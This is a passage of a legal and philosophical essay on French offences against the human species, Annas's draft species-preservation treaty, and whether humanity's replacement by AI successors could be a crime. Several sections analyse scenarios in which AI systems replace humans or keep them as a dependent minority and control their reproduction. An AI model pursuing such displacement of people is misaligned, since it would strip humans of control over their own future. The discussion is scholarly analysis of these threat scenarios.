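Parliament had already made organised eugenics a crime in 1994, in a section on "the protection of the human species", with a maximum sentence of twenty years. But that section was in the part of the penal code that deals with public health, and the *Circulaire du 19 janvier 1995* (1995) presented the offence as one of several protections for the inviolability of the human body. The 2004 law raised the penalty, added cloning, and placed both offences in the same part of the code as crimes against humanity.

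The civil code also contains a broader rule than these offences. *Article 16-4 of the French Civil Code*, published by French Business Law, first states that no one may harm the integrity of the human species. It then bans organised eugenic selection, cloning, and changes to genetic characteristics that aim to modify a person's descendants, with an exception for research into preventing and treating disease.

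Parliament made crimes against the human species out of the first two bans but not the third, on changing inherited traits. This is surprising, because changing those traits is the most direct way of altering the species. A clone carries genes that somebody already has, while an edited embryo might carry genes that no human being has ever had. In May 2021, *Amendement n° 339* (Breton, Corneloup and colleagues, 2021) proposed extending the civil code's definition of eugenics to genetic modification, and the Assembly rejected it. The rejection proves little, since the same article already restricted such modification. But it meant that the eugenics rule was still concerned with choosing among possible people, not with altering them.

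### A smaller crime with a larger name

Title I of Book II of the penal code is called "Crimes against Humanity and the Human Species". As Derechos' *Core international crimes* sets out, its first sub-title covers genocide and other crimes against humanity, and its second covers eugenics and cloning. The two categories differ in almost everything except their position:

| | Crimes against humanity | Crimes against the human species |
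| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts | Murder, enslavement, deportation and others | Organised eugenic selection; reproductive cloning |
| Scale | Part of an attack on civilians | One intervention is enough for cloning |
| Longest sentence | Life | Thirty years, or life for people who act as a group |
| Time limit for prosecution | None | Thirty years, which for a cloned child run from adulthood |

The Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2017-242 du 27 février 2017* (2017) set the current time limits for prosecution. Prosecutors normally have twenty years to bring a case for a serious crime, thirty for a crime against the human species, and unlimited time for genocide and crimes against humanity. A criminal justice law of July 2026 amended French procedure in many places, but the changes collected in Lefebvre Dalloz's *Supplément au Code de procédure pénale 2027* (2026) affect only articles that come after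 the ones setting these limits. The government has also rewritten the entire code of criminal procedure, and the Sénat's *Projet de loi ratifiant l'ordonnance n° 2025-1091 du 19 novembre 2025* (2026) would ratify the new version, so the article numbers may change.

States have abolished time limits for crimes against humanity because they regard them as too grave for anyone to escape prosecution by waiting. French legislators evidently thought cloning less grave than crimes against humanity but graver than ordinary murder, which can no longer be prosecuted after twenty years.

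While the 2004 law was still a bill, the government explained why it wanted a separate category. In April 2003 Brard, who sat with the Communist group in the National Assembly, asked the foreign minister in *Question écrite n° 17056* to propose an amendment to the Rome Statute that would make reproductive cloning a crime against humanity. He quoted a Professor Nisand, who wanted an international court to try cloners, with no time limit on prosecution.

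The government's reply of June 2003 said that cloning was undoubtedly an attack on the human person and human dignity, and in that respect came close to a crime against humanity. But cloning was not a "massive and systematic attack against a population", a defining feature of crimes against humanity, so the bill introduced a new category of crime. The International Criminal Court could try cloners only if states amended its statute, and the first conference that could consider this would not meet before July 2009.

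The reply slightly overstates the legal obstacle, because the Rome Statute requires an attack to be widespread or systematic, not both. Its conclusion is still right, since an act involving one doctor and one embryo is neither.

The reply is a strange justification for the name, though, because it does not mention any injury to the species. It describes a wrong to persons and their dignity that is too small to count as a crime against humanity. If size is the only difference, a government that cloned 10,000 children might be guilty of a crime against humanity, and the word "species", which suggests a larger victim, refers to the smaller offence. Renzo, who would drop the requirement of an attack, would ask only whether cloning violates somebody's basic rights.

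The legal scholar Lochak (2019) draws a better link in *Pénaliser les violations des droits de l'homme ?*, where she writes that "humanity" covers both humankind and humanness, and that lawyers identify humanness with dignity. People who wanted to treat cloning or the breeding of supermen as crimes against humanity could therefore appeal to dignity. She notes that international texts had already called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity in 1997 and 1998, without calling it a crime against humanity. French legislators went further than those texts and put crimes against the human species alongside crimes against humanity.

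But Lochak also points out that dignity has become a catch-all in French criminal law. Legislators used to punish discrimination in the name of equality and pimping in the name of morals, and now punish both in the name of dignity. Because dignity covers so much, it explains rather little about cloning.

### Whom cloning wrongs

Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, so no French court has had to decide what the cloning offence protects. It could protect the cloned child, human dignity or the human species.

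The time limit for prosecution suggests that Parliament imagined a cloned child who might grow up and want to complain. In the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted, the thirty years run from the child's majority if the cloning led to a birth, so prosecutors could charge the doctor until the clone turned 48. The same article sets a similar rule for sexual and violent offences against minors, who often cannot speak up until they are adults.

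It is hard to say what her complaint would be. She cannot say that the doctor left her worse off, because she owes her existence to his crime. This is Parfit's non-identity problem, and French legislators had faced a version of it shortly before. In 2000 France's highest civil court awarded damages to Nicolas Perruche, who was born severely disabled after doctors failed to detect his mother's rubella. She would have had an abortion if she had known. Parliament responded in March 2002 with a law under which nobody may claim damages merely for having been born. Two years later it made reproductive cloning a crime, although the clone, the most obvious victim, could complain of little except having been born.

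A clone's health might give her a more specific grievance. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) reports that cloning in animals produced a successful pregnancy only three to five per cent of the time. About a third of the offspring died shortly before or after birth, and some that seemed healthy later developed diabetes, heart disease or weak immune systems. Doing this to a human child would be appalling. Yet a clone who lived to forty with a bad heart would not have existed without the doctor's crime, so she could not claim that it was bad for her overall unless her life was not worth living.

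The philosopher Hans Jonas thought a clone would have a complaint even if cloning had not made her worse off. Annas and colleagues quote his claim that cloning is a crime against the clone, because people need some ignorance about themselves to become themselves freely. A clone and everyone around her would know too much about how her life might go. A girl cloned from a famous violinist, for example, would grow up among people who expected her to play. Identical twins also share a genotype, but neither has lived the other's life first.

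If Jonas is right, the doctor has wronged the child without harming her, like the burglar in the empty house. A grown clone could reasonably be glad to be alive and still resent what the doctor did. But this may not justify a thirty-year sentence, since many parents burden their children with plans for a musical career, and that is not a crime.

The wrong done to the child cannot fully explain the offence, because the doctor is equally guilty if the pregnancy fails and there is nobody to make Jonas's complaint. The law might be punishing an attempt to wrong a child, as it punishes a man who shoots and misses, but his target is usually a person who already exists, whereas the child does not exist when the doctor acts.

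Dignity raises the same problem. If the law protects the child's dignity, the offence requires a child. If it protects everyone's, it is unclear how conceiving one baby in a clinic degrades someone on another continent. That person may find the idea repugnant, but Roxin denies that breaking a taboo injures a protected interest, so he would not accept repugnance as enough.

A single act of cloning does not injure the human species either. One clone adds no new gene to the human population and removes none, and tens of millions of identical twins already share their genotype with somebody. Annas and colleagues argue that human beings have always reproduced sexually, and that cloning would change a fundamental characteristic of the species by making this optional. That would happen only if cloning became an established practice. The first clone would be a step towards it, and perhaps French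 law punishes that step, with a fine of 7.5 million euros, because later ones would be harder to prevent.

The offence is then best explained as punishing both a wrong to a child who may never exist and the first instance of a practice that Parliament feared on everyone's behalf. People who want to criminalise consensual replacement by AI have to answer the objection that it leaves no one worse off. They can reply that France already imposes one of its heaviest penalties for an act that leaves no one clearly worse off.

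The ban on cloning is a weaker precedent for replacement by AI than it looks. After the last generation, no human being would be left to ask whether they had been wronged, as a clone can. Humanity could also die out because people chose not to have children, which requires no act like the doctor's in cloning. AI successors are more like clones. If they turned out to be conscious, they too would owe their existence to the people who made them. They could not complain of having been made instead of some happier being, but they might complain that their makers had designed them to serve, or had decided in advance what they would want.

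### A treaty to preserve the species

French law applies to French citizens and French territory, with some extensions. Cloners could move to a country without a ban, so several people wanted a treaty.

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, allows interventions on the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of descendants. Its explanatory report says that misuse of earlier medical advances endangered individuals or societies, whereas genetics may put the human species itself at risk. A 1998 protocol added a ban on cloning human beings, but neither text created an international crime.

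In *The Man on the Moon, Immortality, and Other Millennial Myths* (2000), the American health lawyer George Annas discussed whether altering the species could become a new category of crime against humanity. In 2002, Annas and the lawyers Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi published a draft treaty, the "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", which grew out of a conference at Boston University in September 2001.

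The draft's first article would oblige states to prohibit anyone from starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that have been intentionally modified in inheritable ways. The second would do the same for cloning. States would also have to supervise fertility clinics and laboratories, a conference of the parties would oversee the treaty, and no state could make reservations. Annas and colleagues also wanted both prohibited acts to become international crimes. They thought that the International Criminal Court should eventually have jurisdiction, but that establishing the new crimes somewhere mattered more than widening the definition of crimes against humanity.

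They make four arguments. The experiments would endanger the women and children involved. Cloned children would lose an open future, as Jonas had feared. If parents could choose a whole genome, it would be hard to stop them from choosing particular traits, so a new eugenics would follow. The end result might be a new species or subspecies, which some writers call the "posthuman".

Annas and colleagues pay most attention to the last argument because they think others have neglected it. They argue that cloning would lead people to try to make "better" children. If they succeeded, the altered people would come to see everyone else as inferior, and perhaps as fit for slavery or slaughter. The unaltered might attack first out of fear. Annas and colleagues consider genocide a predictable result, so they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction and the unaccountable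 genetic engineer a potential bioterrorist.

Each step in this chain is possible, but "predictable" seems too strong. People have committed genocide against groups whose genes hardly differed from their own, and existing differences in height, health and intelligence haven't produced a war between the gifted and the rest. Annas and colleagues borrow the forecast of a split between the "GenRich" and the "naturals" from the geneticist Lee Silver, who expected it to result from parents seeking advantages for their children. That would probably take many generations, with a good deal of intermarriage.

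Others doubted that a ban could work. Silver thought parents' wishes and the market would make the technologies unstoppable. Gregory Stock, who advocated redesigning human beings, argued that a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would gain by leaving it and capturing the trade. The writer Colin Tudge thought most people might reject the technologies without a ban. Annas and colleagues replied that governments around the world had already condemned cloning, and so had an unusual chance to practise controlling a dangerous technology together. They were also unimpressed by cloning's most enthusiastic supporters, the Raelians, who had set up a company to pursue immortality through it. The Raelians are a sect whose French founder teaches that extraterrestrials created humanity in their laboratories, and Fenech asked about movements of this sort in Paris.

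Annas and colleagues call cloning and inheritable alteration "crimes against humanity of a unique sort" because they can change the essence of humanity and so the foundation of human rights. Annas later called them "type II crimes against humanity", which distinguishes them from the Nuremberg crimes but leaves open what the two types have in common. Murdering civilians injures humanness in every victim, whereas altering an embryo changes which features future human beings have, and the resulting child may be healthy, free and well treated. If "humanity" means humanness in the first type and the human species in the second, the two types have little in common besides the word.

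### Fenton's objection

In 2007 the philosopher Elizabeth Fenton objected that Annas was misusing the language of human rights. She argued that people tend to treat human rights as overriding, so that showing a technology violates them is enough to reject it. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that a violation will actually occur, and Fenton said Annas had not. In her view, the appeal to human rights added little to the debate about genetic enhancement.

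The argument about genocide illustrates her point. If altered people one day enslaved unaltered ones, the slavers would be violating human rights, and there are already laws against slavery. A doctor who edited an embryo two centuries earlier would have helped make the slavers' existence possible, but so would the slavers' ancestors.

The argument about foundations has a different weakness. Annas and colleagues say that membership in the human species is central to the meaning of human rights, so changing the species threatens those rights. In their draft, they also fear that altered people would be treated unequally or deprived of their rights. These two ideas are hard to reconcile. If a person's rights depend on her being biologically human, someone with heavily altered genes might really lack them, and treating her unequally would not be unjust. But it surely would be, so her rights must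 rest on something that survives the alteration, and changing the species does not threaten their foundation.

The 2002 article came out before Fenton's but contains material for three replies to it. The first is that the early experiments would violate somebody's rights. Women would supply the eggs and carry the pregnancies, and the children would be subjects of research that most scientists considered unsafe. Annas and colleagues thought safety alone justified a treaty. This reply meets Fenton's demand only until the techniques become safe, and the victims it identifies are women and children rather than the species.

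Annas and colleagues also compare genetic engineering with nuclear weapons, which states regulate without waiting for somebody to use one. States can agree by treaty not to spread such weapons without showing that building a warhead violates anyone's rights. Borrowing from environmental law, they would place the burden of proof on people who want to go ahead, which they argue requires outlawing the activity until its proponents persuade legislators to change the law. This is a sensible answer, but it supports Fenton's point about vocabulary, because the offence would consist in creating a danger and there would be no reason to call it a crime against humanity.

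The most promising reply is that a change to the species affects everyone, so only a body that represents everyone should decide on it. Annas and colleagues make this argument, and they see the United Nations as the only existing candidate. They hold that no individual scientist or corporation has the moral warrant to redesign human beings, any more than to design a lethal virus. Taking part in public decisions is a recognised human right. If a company settled the future of the species by itself, billions of people could object immediately that it had denied them a say, without waiting for a genocide.

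Fenton could answer that every couple who have children slightly alter the genetic future of the species, and nobody thinks they need a vote or international permission. The reply to Fenton therefore depends on distinguishing the small effects of ordinary choices from deliberate change on a large scale, and one edited child is much more like the former. The reply would be most convincing if applied to an act that altered everyone's situation at once, which no embryologist can perform.

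### What the category misses in the replacement cases

None of the four ways of replacing humanity involves cloning, and none has to involve choosing who is born based on their genes, so the French offences don't cover most of them.

Killing everyone would end the human species, but under French law it would not be a crime against the human species. Prosecutors would have to charge the killer with crimes against humanity or with billions of murders. The eugenics offence covers organising a selection of people, so it might apply if the killer spared those with particular genes, but not if the killer spared nobody.

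Imposed childlessness looks more like eugenics, since twentieth-century governments sterilised people in its name. But they sterilised some people to improve the heredity of later generations, whereas no group is favoured if an infection sterilises everyone. A prosecutor could argue that choosing nobody is the most extreme form of selection, but French courts, like the International Criminal Court, must interpret criminal offences strictly.

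In this case the existing law might even do harm. Annas and colleagues concede that cloning could save humanity from extinction if a catastrophe made everyone sterile, although they saw no such need in the near future. Neither their draft treaty nor the French offence makes an exception for it. If the infection left some women with usable eggs and a doctor in Lyon cloned a child to keep humanity going, that doctor would be guilty of a crime against the human species under the wording of the penal code. French law has a general defence of necessity, but it covers acts that save a person or property from present or imminent danger. The sterile population would be in good health, and the species is neither a person nor property. A sympathetic court would no doubt find a way to avoid a conviction. The case still suggests that the offence protects the way humans have reproduced until now, not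 the survival of the species.

The eugenics offence is most likely to apply if humans survive as a dependent minority. If AI systems kept a few hundred thousand people alive and decided who could have children with whom, they would literally be organising the selection of persons. If they cloned people to keep up numbers, that would fit the cloning offence. Kindness is no defence, and neither offence requires suffering, which was the obstacle to charging "other inhumane acts" under the Rome Statute. But a court must be able to try the offender. French courts can convict companies, which the International Criminal Court cannot, but no court can convict an AI system, and the people who set up the arrangement might be long dead. If the AI systems let people marry whom they liked and ran everything else, they would not be selecting anyone, and the category would not apply.

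Consensual replacement involves no selection and no intervention. A world government that encouraged people to stop having children would not be favouring some births over others. The ban on propaganda would not apply either, because it covers only eugenics and cloning. Shiller's variation, which keeps token human communities, comes closer to a crime against the human species. If officials chose the members for their genes, they might be guilty of eugenics, though for that selection and not for the replacement itself.

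Annas's draft treaty would not cover replacement by AI either, since it applies only to embryos and reproductive cells. It would apply to an engineer who edited a single gene in an embryo, but not to one who built a successor to humanity out of silicon.

The reasons behind the treaty apply more widely than its text. Annas and colleagues feared that human beings would create a new kind of being, more capable than themselves, that would come to see them as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. That fear applies to advanced AI at least as well as to edited children, who would grow up in human families and could have children with other human beings. The comparison with weapons and the demand that developers prove their product safe before proceeding don't depend on genes either. These reasons support laws against endangering people, and they count against killing, imposed childlessness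 and the dependent minority, which all have ordinary victims.

The argument that no company or scientist has the right to decide for everyone also applies to AI. By that argument, a firm would be wrong to knowingly start an irreversible replacement on its own authority, even if it meant to treat the survivors well. In a consensual replacement, however, everyone has decided, which a United Nations vote could never achieve, so on the democratic argument the replacement would be about as legitimate as a decision can be.

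Some critics of Annas's emphasis on genes would instead protect the autonomy of future people, and regard the present generation as holding it in trust for them. This approach explains better than the French offences do why it would be wrong to leave humans as a dependent minority. The minority's genes might be intact, but the generation that handed power to the machines would have given away decisions that belonged to its descendants. The approach gives no grounds for objecting to a generation that leaves no descendants, unless people who will never exist can be beneficiaries of a trust.

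That leaves the first sentence of article 16-4, which provides that no one may harm the integrity of the human species. Its wording is broad enough to cover extinction, since it would be perverse to count removing a gene from the species as harm to its integrity but not removing the species itself. In November 2023, during the debate on a constitutional right to abortion, *Amendement n° CL5* (Bazin and Hetzel, 2023) proposed adding the same sentence to the French Constitution.

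However, the sentence is in the civil code and prescribes no penalty. It appears among rules about the human body, and the examples that follow it concern what doctors may do to embryos and genes. A judge would probably read it in that context and hesitate to find in it a duty to preserve the species, since that would oblige people to have children if everyone else had stopped. Even if the integrity of the species included its survival, the rule would cover a decision that harmed no one only if a lineage could be injured even though none of its members was.

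## Can the human species itself be a victim?

Suppose the human lineage ended and no human had any complaint. Someone who still called this an offence against the species could mean that the species was harmed, that the world lost something valuable, or that the last generation gave away what it was holding for others. These claims need different defences. They also have different implications for replacement by AI, because happy successors might reduce the loss of value but would not reduce the harm to the species.

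### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing, and the philosopher David Hull worked out the consequences in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). Most people instead think of a species as a kind of thing, like gold. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, and if all the gold in the universe vanished, colliding stars could make more. On Ghiselin and Hull's view, *Homo sapiens* began at a certain time and place, has changed since, and cannot start again once it ends. Each human being is a part of it, as a cell is part of a body.

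The argument from evolution is that human beings are united by descent rather than by a shared feature. The members of a kind must share some feature that makes them members, but natural selection can alter any feature of a species, and new mutations appear in every generation. A baby with a mutation that nobody has had before is human because her parents are. A creature on a distant planet with exactly the same genes would not be human, because it would not be descended from humans.

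Some philosophers disagree, including Philip Kitcher, who replied in 1984 that species are sets of organisms. Biologists also still argue about where one species stops and another begins. Bioy, in *The use of the notion of humanity in French law*, treats this uncertainty as a reason for lawyers to avoid the word "species". He thinks the French Parliament awkwardly gave legal reality to an entity that has none in biology. Hull would say that the entity is real, but his view makes the French offences look stranger, because a cloned or edited child would descend from human beings and so would belong to the lineage as much as anyone else.

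Hull's view also implies that AI successors would not belong to the human species, however closely engineers copied human thought. Moravec's "mind children" would be human creations rather than biological descendants.

### Whether a lineage can be harmed

Something can be an individual without having interests. Mont Blanc is an individual with a long history. Quarrying it away would harm climbers and hotel owners, but it is hard to believe that this would harm the mountain. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that species have no interests, because having interests requires something like wants or aims. Individual elephants have these, but the species does not. If we have a duty to save elephants from extinction, we owe it to the people, including future people, who would miss them.

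The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III disagreed. He thought of a species as a form of life that organisms carry forward, and he called extinction "superkilling" because it ends births as well as lives. Lawrence Johnson argued in *A Morally Deep World* (1991) that a species has interests of its own. The best argument for this is that a drought is bad for an oak even though the oak feels nothing, so perhaps a species can also be worse off without being conscious.

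Comparing a species to an organism fails when we ask what would be good for the species. An oak's roots and leaves work together to keep the tree alive, so some things are good for the tree. The members of a species do not work together in this way. Male lions kill other lions' cubs, and no lion hunts for the sake of lions in general. It is also unclear whether a species is better off with 8 billion members than with 50,000, or whether it has died or flourished if it slowly evolves into something else.

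Ronald Sandler and Judith Crane examined Johnson's argument in 2006 and concluded that even if *Homo sapiens* had moral standing of its own, this would settle much less than people suppose. That seems right, because if the species had important interests, a country with a falling birth rate would have to weigh them against a woman's wish to have no children, yet hardly anyone thinks her choice injures a third party.

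People may mean something other than a biological lineage when they speak of humanity as a victim. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what extinction would bring to an end, suggests that most people, when pressed, treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of its parts, rather than simply as all living humans. This supports the idea that humanity can be a victim, because the law recognises that companies have interests, and a thief can steal from a company without stealing from any particular shareholder. But the members of a solvent company can also vote to wind it up without anyone regarding the company as their victim. If humanity is like a company, replacement by AI with everyone's consent looks like such a vote.

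Anyone who accepts that the species has interests will say that we owe it a duty to keep it going, and that replacing humans breaks this duty even if they consent. The successors' consciousness, happiness and numbers would make no difference, just as the birth of a happy stranger does not compensate a murdered man. On the same theory, there is very little objection to leaving humans as a dependent minority, since a few hundred thousand well-fed people could keep the lineage going indefinitely.

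### A loss that nobody suffers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might have a very long future.

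Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, had made a related claim in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), his book about nuclear war. He wrote that extinction, unlike individual deaths, cuts off births as well as lives. The New York Review of Books describes his image of humanity as a child whose adulthood is in jeopardy, so that its extinction would be "a death in the cradle". Taken literally, the image makes humanity a dead child and therefore a victim, which returns us to the idea of a lineage with interests.

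It makes more sense as a claim about promise. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) defends a similar idea, that extinction any time soon would be regrettable because humanity still has important work to do, and contrasts it with the view that extinction would be bad because of all the welfare it would prevent. AI successors might finish some of this work for us, such as finding the laws of physics, and perhaps sooner than we would, but nobody else can learn to live together in peace for us.

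Not everyone thinks there would be any such loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts theories about extinction into three types. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for example because it involves pain and early deaths. Further-loss views add that humanity's absence afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionist views hold that humanity's absence would be better. Torres applies all three to an extinction caused by a superintelligence with the wrong values. If replacement were consensual and the last generation were content, almost nothing about it would be objectionable on an equivalence view, so only a further-loss view could support a new crime.

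### Frick and the value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, so preserving it is the appropriate response.

The second reason appeals to people who accept the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself make the world better. The intuition explains why a couple who stop at two children do nothing wrong. It also makes consensual replacement look harmless, since replacement would only prevent more people from being added. Frick's second reason lets someone be neutral about each extra person but not about the end of humanity. Similarly, someone can think the world needs no more tigers than a healthy population and still think losing the last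 of them would be terrible.

Neutrality has its own problem, which the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. Here is an example with two people, where the numbers stand for how well each person's life goes.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | never born |

Outcome 2 seems better than outcome 1, because it contains more well-being and shares it more equally. Anything worse than outcome 1 would then also be worse than outcome 2. But if adding Ben is neutral, outcome 3 is not worse than outcome 2. So outcome 3 is not worse than outcome 1 either, even though Anna is worse off in it and nobody gains. Someone who excuses consensual replacement on the grounds that adding people is neutral might therefore have to say that an extinction which made the last generation unhappy was no worse than a future in which they were happy and had children.

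On Frick's second answer, the duty to keep humanity going is owed to nobody. Similarly, a man who owns the only copy of a great poem and burns it has failed to respond properly to something valuable, but he has not wronged the poem. This account needs no victim, which is its main advantage over Macleod's idea of damage to humankind.

Whether AI successors would satisfy Frick depends on what is valuable about humanity. *‘Humanity’* reports that he asks what the "survival of humanity" means but gives no positive answer. If humanity is valuable because it can reason, make music and recognise moral duties, conscious AI systems with those abilities could carry on what was valuable about it, though unconscious ones presumably could not.

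But people can also value a particular thing, and not just its qualities. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes the view that humanity is an appropriate object of "conservative valuing", citing Frick and the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, few people would exchange an old friend for a slightly kinder one. On this view, the fact that AI successors would be happier or more numerous does little to justify replacing us. But Cohen allowed that the reason can be outweighed, and Shiller imagines successors whose lives would be far better than ours. Someone who holds the conservative view would need to say how much better is enough to justify replacement, and it is hard to see how to choose that threshold.

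### Jonas and the right to die out

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that our first duty is to ensure that humanity exists, and that we must act so that genuine human life can continue on earth. He thought an individual's right to commit suicide was open to argument, but that humanity has no such right in any circumstances. His view would rule out replacing humanity with AI even if everyone consented.

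Jonas said that, strictly speaking, we owe this duty to the idea of Man and not to future individuals. That idea, he said, demands that there be human beings to embody it. It is puzzling how an idea could demand anything. His more down-to-earth argument is that only human beings can take responsibility for anything, so anyone who cares about responsibility must want beings who can bear it to exist. His model of responsibility was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges anyone nearby to look after it.

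The argument from responsibility seems to allow replacement by AI systems that could bear responsibility themselves. Jonas would have denied that such systems are possible. He thought that a living thing has a stake in the world because it must keep taking in matter to stay alive, and that a machine has no purposes of its own because it has no such need. Many people would now dispute this, and an AI system that had to earn the electricity it ran on might raise doubts even on Jonas's terms. His example of the baby is also weak here, because a baby must already exist to make demands on people, and no such baby exists when a generation decides to have no children.

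However, Jonas's principle is to preserve "genuine" human life, and a comfortable minority that could decide nothing for itself would not be living that kind of life. His duty therefore forbids reducing humanity to such a minority as well as replacing it by consent, no matter how happy or numerous the successors are.

### A species held in trust

In 1790 Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. The lawyer Edith Brown Weiss gave the idea a legal form in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). She treats each generation as both a beneficiary of the planet and a trustee, holding it for the benefit of later generations. She argues that each generation must pass on a diverse inheritance in no worse condition than it received, and give its successors equal access to it.

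Living people owe this duty to their human successors. Like the trust that some of Annas's critics describe, it therefore forbids leaving those successors as a dependent minority, but if people agreed to be replaced and left no successors, the duty would be owed to no one.

English trust law has dealt with a small version of this problem. Under *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries who are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole fund can agree to end the trust and share out the money. If more beneficiaries could still be born, a court must also approve the change on their behalf. But judges have long let trustees pay out the fund once the woman whose future children would benefit is clearly too old to have children. The law protects her possible children in case they are born, and does not require her to have any.

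A charity is a better comparison because it exists for a purpose and needs no named beneficiaries. If the founder's purpose becomes impossible, a court can apply the money to something similar. A home for retired lamplighters might become a home for retired electricians. If humanity holds civilisation in trust for a purpose such as preserving knowledge, AI systems could replace humans as the electricians replaced the lamplighters, and a larger number of happier AI systems might serve the purpose better. But a charity has a founder and a document stating its purpose. Nobody founded humanity, at least on a secular view, so humans, as the trustees, would have to decide the purpose themselves.

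### Williams and loyalty to the species

Perhaps these theories have trouble because they look for a reason that would convince even an impartial observer. Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening the end of the species, leaving our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two. If he is right, the case against replacement depends on whether people may be partial to their own kind.

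The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended the ethical importance of being human in an essay called *The Human Prejudice*. In a summary quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that some philosophers attack this importance as a prejudice similar to racism or sexism, and that their attack involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". He argued that human beings matter to us. He did not claim that they matter more than other animals to the universe, because he thought the universe has no point of view. He also thought the comparison with racism fails, because a racist who wants to justify himself usually has to invent facts about the people he despises, whereas "there's a human being in that burning house" needs no further support as a reason to help.

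Williams ended by imagining benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to manage the earth and decide, after careful study, that it would be better to remove us. Some people might accept that the aliens' judgment was impartial. Williams thought the only question left then would be which side one was on. The scenario is very close to Shiller's argument if AI systems take the place of the aliens, except that Shiller rules out force.

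Most philosophers who write on the subject disagree with Williams. *Science and Speciesism* reports that only a minority of ethicists have explicitly defended speciesism, the preference for one's own species, including Williams and, more recently, Shelly Kagan. Kagan thinks most people care about persons rather than *Homo sapiens* as such, and would readily include a fictional person like Superman, who comes from another planet. That view would favour AI persons as much as human ones. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, objected that people have heard "which side are you on?" before, usually in wartime, from those who wanted to stop them thinking.

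*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams and sets out several complaints by the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Savulescu argues that Williams underestimates the similarities between speciesism and racism, relies on a disputed theory that a person's reasons must come from motives they already have, and ignores how arbitrary it is which species one belongs to. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) connects this dispute to genetic enhancement, whose supporters tend to think that species membership is morally irrelevant.

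Savulescu's point about arbitrariness is a strong objection to the claim that a human being's pain matters more than an equal pain in a conscious AI system, but a weaker objection to loyalty. The family someone is born into is also arbitrary, yet most people still think that a mother may feed her own children first, and she can do so without believing that other children matter less. Similarly, human beings could refuse to make way for happier successors without denying that those successors would matter.

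Loyalty is a weak objection to consensual replacement, though. People who resist Williams's aliens are defending human beings who want to go on living. If every human being had freely chosen to be the last generation, loyalty to them would mean respecting that choice. Someone who tried to stop them for the sake of the species would be like a man who wants grandsons to carry on the family name and doesn't care whether his daughter wants children.

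### Feinberg and harmless wrongs

Even if Frick or Jonas is right that ending humanity by agreement would be wrong, that alone would not justify making it a crime. Many wrongs, like breaking a promise to a friend, are not crimes. Feinberg gave the fullest modern account of where criminal law should stop in his four-volume *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988). His harm principle holds that preventing harm to people other than the offender is always a good reason for a criminal law, if the law would be effective and no equally effective method would do less damage to other values. He defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs that person. A boxer who breaks his opponent's nose does no harm in this sense, because his opponent agreed to the fight. The only other good reason Feinberg accepted was the need to prevent serious offence to unwilling observers.

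The final volume, *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), is about evils that give no one a grievance. Feinberg thought that some of these are connected to people's welfare, as in Parfit's non-identity problem, where a choice brings worse-off people into existence instead of better-off ones. Others, which he called free-floating, are not connected to anybody's interests. Feinberg did not deny that these could be real evils, or that preventing them counts for something. But a prisoner does have a grievance, and it is hard to justify imprisoning someone to prevent an evil that nobody could complain about.

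Feinberg found it hardest to answer an example from the writer Irving Kristol, who asked whether a liberal would allow well-paid, willing gladiators to fight to the death in Yankee Stadium. Feinberg replied partly that crowds who learned to enjoy such shows would become dangerous to others. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on harm to ordinary victims, and consensual replacement by AI has none.

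Feinberg had already considered that case in his 1974 paper, where he imagined all human beings agreeing never to have children again. He concluded that the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights. On his later principles it would be a free-floating evil, perhaps the largest there could be. One could object that a theory designed for pornography and gambling should not be used to decide something as large as the fate of the species. Feinberg's theory does allow for size, since an evil that counts for something could count for a great deal if it were large enough. But he never suggested that such an evil would justify making people have children.

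### The German incest case

German criminal lawyers have debated the same question in terms of protected interests. Roxin criticises the Federal Constitutional Court's 2008 ruling on incest, which concerned a man who had grown up apart from his sister, met her as an adult and had children with her. German courts had imprisoned him several times for incest.

*Criminal liability of sibling incest is constitutional* (2008), the Federal Constitutional Court's English summary of its decision, gives three purposes for Germany's ban: protecting the family, protecting the weaker partner, and preventing genetic disease. The court held, by seven votes to one, that these purposes together justified the law, against the background of society's long-standing conviction that incest deserves punishment. Thirteen of the twenty countries in a survey the judges commissioned also punished sex between consenting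 adult siblings, though France did not.

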